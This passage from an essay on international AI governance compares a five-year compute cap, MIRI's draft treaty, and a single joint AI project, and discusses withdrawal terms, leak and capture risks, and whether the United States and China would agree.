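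Finke recommends a cap that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or end it.

Based on Fearon's bargaining model, a short, renewable agreement should be easier to negotiate. But under this version, a state that wants to race can simply reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke partly addresses this by suggesting that agreement among some of the members could be enough to move to the next phase.

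The cap would also become less effective over time, even if no one raised it, because better data and algorithms would let AI keep improving. Finke accepts this. MIRI's draft would ban research into more efficient training, and its Director-General could lower the thresholds immediately if delay would be dangerous, subject to Council approval within 30 days. By comparison, it took 27 months to add Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

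Finke would let a member withdraw on four months' notice, which is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements in a study the paper cites. The short notice is meant for a case where an outsider acquires enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members should have time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

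MIRI's long notice period protects the remaining members from a state that leaves, whereas Finke's short one protects a member from a state that never joined. MIRI would deal with such an outsider by denying it chips and, ultimately, by force. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably stop it, which seems safer for a treaty that must work before chip tracking is mature.

### A single international project

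A treaty could also reserve dangerous AI development for one joint project. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, arrive at this option largely by elimination. They think professional norms are too weak when one developer can gain a lot by harming others. National standards are more promising, but a race between countries pressures every government to relax them.

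They think the only multilateral approach with a strong record for powerful military technologies is a non-proliferation agreement combined with norms on use. They call this NPT+ and think it may be the necessary foundation for AI governance. But AI may have features that make non-proliferation less effective than it was for nuclear weapons.

Verified limits on everyone's development would cover more of the risks, but Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that some of the verification problems may have no technical solution. They also find no clear case in which great powers held back a powerful military technology without having a substitute. The INF Treaty fits this pattern, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept missiles on submarines and aircraft. The ABM Treaty fits less well, because missile defences had no close substitute. But the defences of 1972 worked poorly, and the United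 States left the treaty when it wanted better ones.

They therefore suggest reconsidering an international monopoly, which many scholars and policymakers favoured for atomic energy in the 1940s. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, but countries might lose some sovereignty.

Monitoring would be easier than under a cap if only the joint project could have large AI clusters, because any other large cluster would be a violation and inspectors wouldn't need to see its code or data. Under a cap, thousands of data centres might lawfully run large numbers of chips, so inspectors would need to know what each site was computing. This advantage depends on the project running most of the world's AI services as well as training the models. If private companies kept large data centres to serve their customers, inspectors would again have to tell lawful use from forbidden training.

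That would require states to give up much more sovereignty. They would depend on the project for a technology that their armies and economies used every day, and would have to agree on who controlled it. The Baruch Plan failed over a similar question. The United States wanted to keep its atomic bombs until international controls were working, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. An AI monopoly would raise the same dispute over whether the leading state should hand over its models before its rivals had closed their own projects.

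Finke sees further difficulties with making a global project a condition for relaxing a cap. The project could become powerful relative to any single member, so most governments would hesitate to create it. And if the agreement required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the cap in force for everyone by refusing.

A monopoly would remove the pressure to beat a competitor, which is an advantage if the main danger is a rushed and misaligned system. It would not make the project's own systems safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly is most feasible.

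### Power, leaks and capture

A monopoly would concentrate the most power, but MIRI's agency would also have a lot. It would set the limits on training, decide which research was legal, and place auditors inside selected organisations. It might also monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who had worked on forbidden topics. This monitoring would be practicable, since MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, but it would give an international body extraordinary power over private citizens.

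MIRI replies partly by proposing checks on the agency. The Director-General would serve at most two four-year terms, and two-thirds of the Council could end a term early. Emergency changes to the thresholds would lapse after 30 days unless a Council majority approved them, and every member would have to accept changes to the treaty's main text. MIRI also says states could split up the agency's tasks, so that a central body only set limits and states made their own arrangements for verification and enforcement.

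These checks protect member governments better than they protect researchers, who would have no vote on the Council and might have no court to appeal to.

Leaks would be dangerous because the agency would collect secrets from every member. It would have access to the code and data for medium-sized training runs, and could ask for copies of the models. MIRI proposes that staff work under supervision and log what they access, with limits on what inspectors pass on.

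The research division is harder to protect. Members would have to send it reports of accidental discoveries that fall under the research restrictions, including ways to train models more cheaply, so it could build up the world's best collection of methods for evading the cap. The draft also entitles every member to a representative in the division, so a government that planned to cheat would already have someone inside. MIRI suggests compartmentalizing information as intelligence agencies do, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

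Regulatory capture could occur at the international agency or among national and local regulators. MIRI concedes that states may doubt the agency's independence from its most powerful members. ControlAI's plan is vulnerable because it depends on national regulators who can resist their own governments. Chinese regulators answer to a ruling party that may want its companies to succeed, and local officials favour particular companies. After 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported air pollution and disabled monitors to protect their industries, and this changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

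Outside inspectors could help counter local evasion if the central government wanted the treaty to work. China already admits IAEA staff to some civilian nuclear sites, although its nuclear regulators are not independent either. If the central government wanted to cheat, nobody inside the country could stop it.

### Whether the great powers would sign

The United States and China show little sign of wanting any of these treaties. The Center for American Progress reports that on 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A player in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma reasons this way, and the argument would count against a treaty only if nobody could verify what China did. But the two governments are not discussing verification. The dialogue and incident channel they agreed to in September have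 no verification or enforcement mechanisms, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out.

Chris McGuire, an official in the Biden administration, wants US-China talks to produce some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American development. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would turn a dialogue about reducing risks into an arms control negotiation. It considers even agreed red lines on cyber operations and biosecurity too ambitious for the next phase.

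MIRI replies that its draft shows what governments could do once they recognised the danger, not what they would sign today. Finke similarly assumes that the parties take AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. This is a fair way to design a treaty, but the assumption removes much of the difficulty. Governments that were so afraid of an AI race would need less enforcement than these drafts provide. Less worried governments might need more and would be less willing to accept it.

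MIRI also suggests that the United States and China could start by verifying each other's compliance, giving up as little autonomy and secrecy as possible, and bring in other states later. Neither would then have to accept a council on which eight other governments could order an inspection of its data centres. But they would need Taiwan's cooperation from the start because of its chip factories, and Taiwan could not easily sign because China does not recognise it as a state. MIRI cites a precedent from nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. A purely bilateral AI treaty would have no such agency to carry out inspections.
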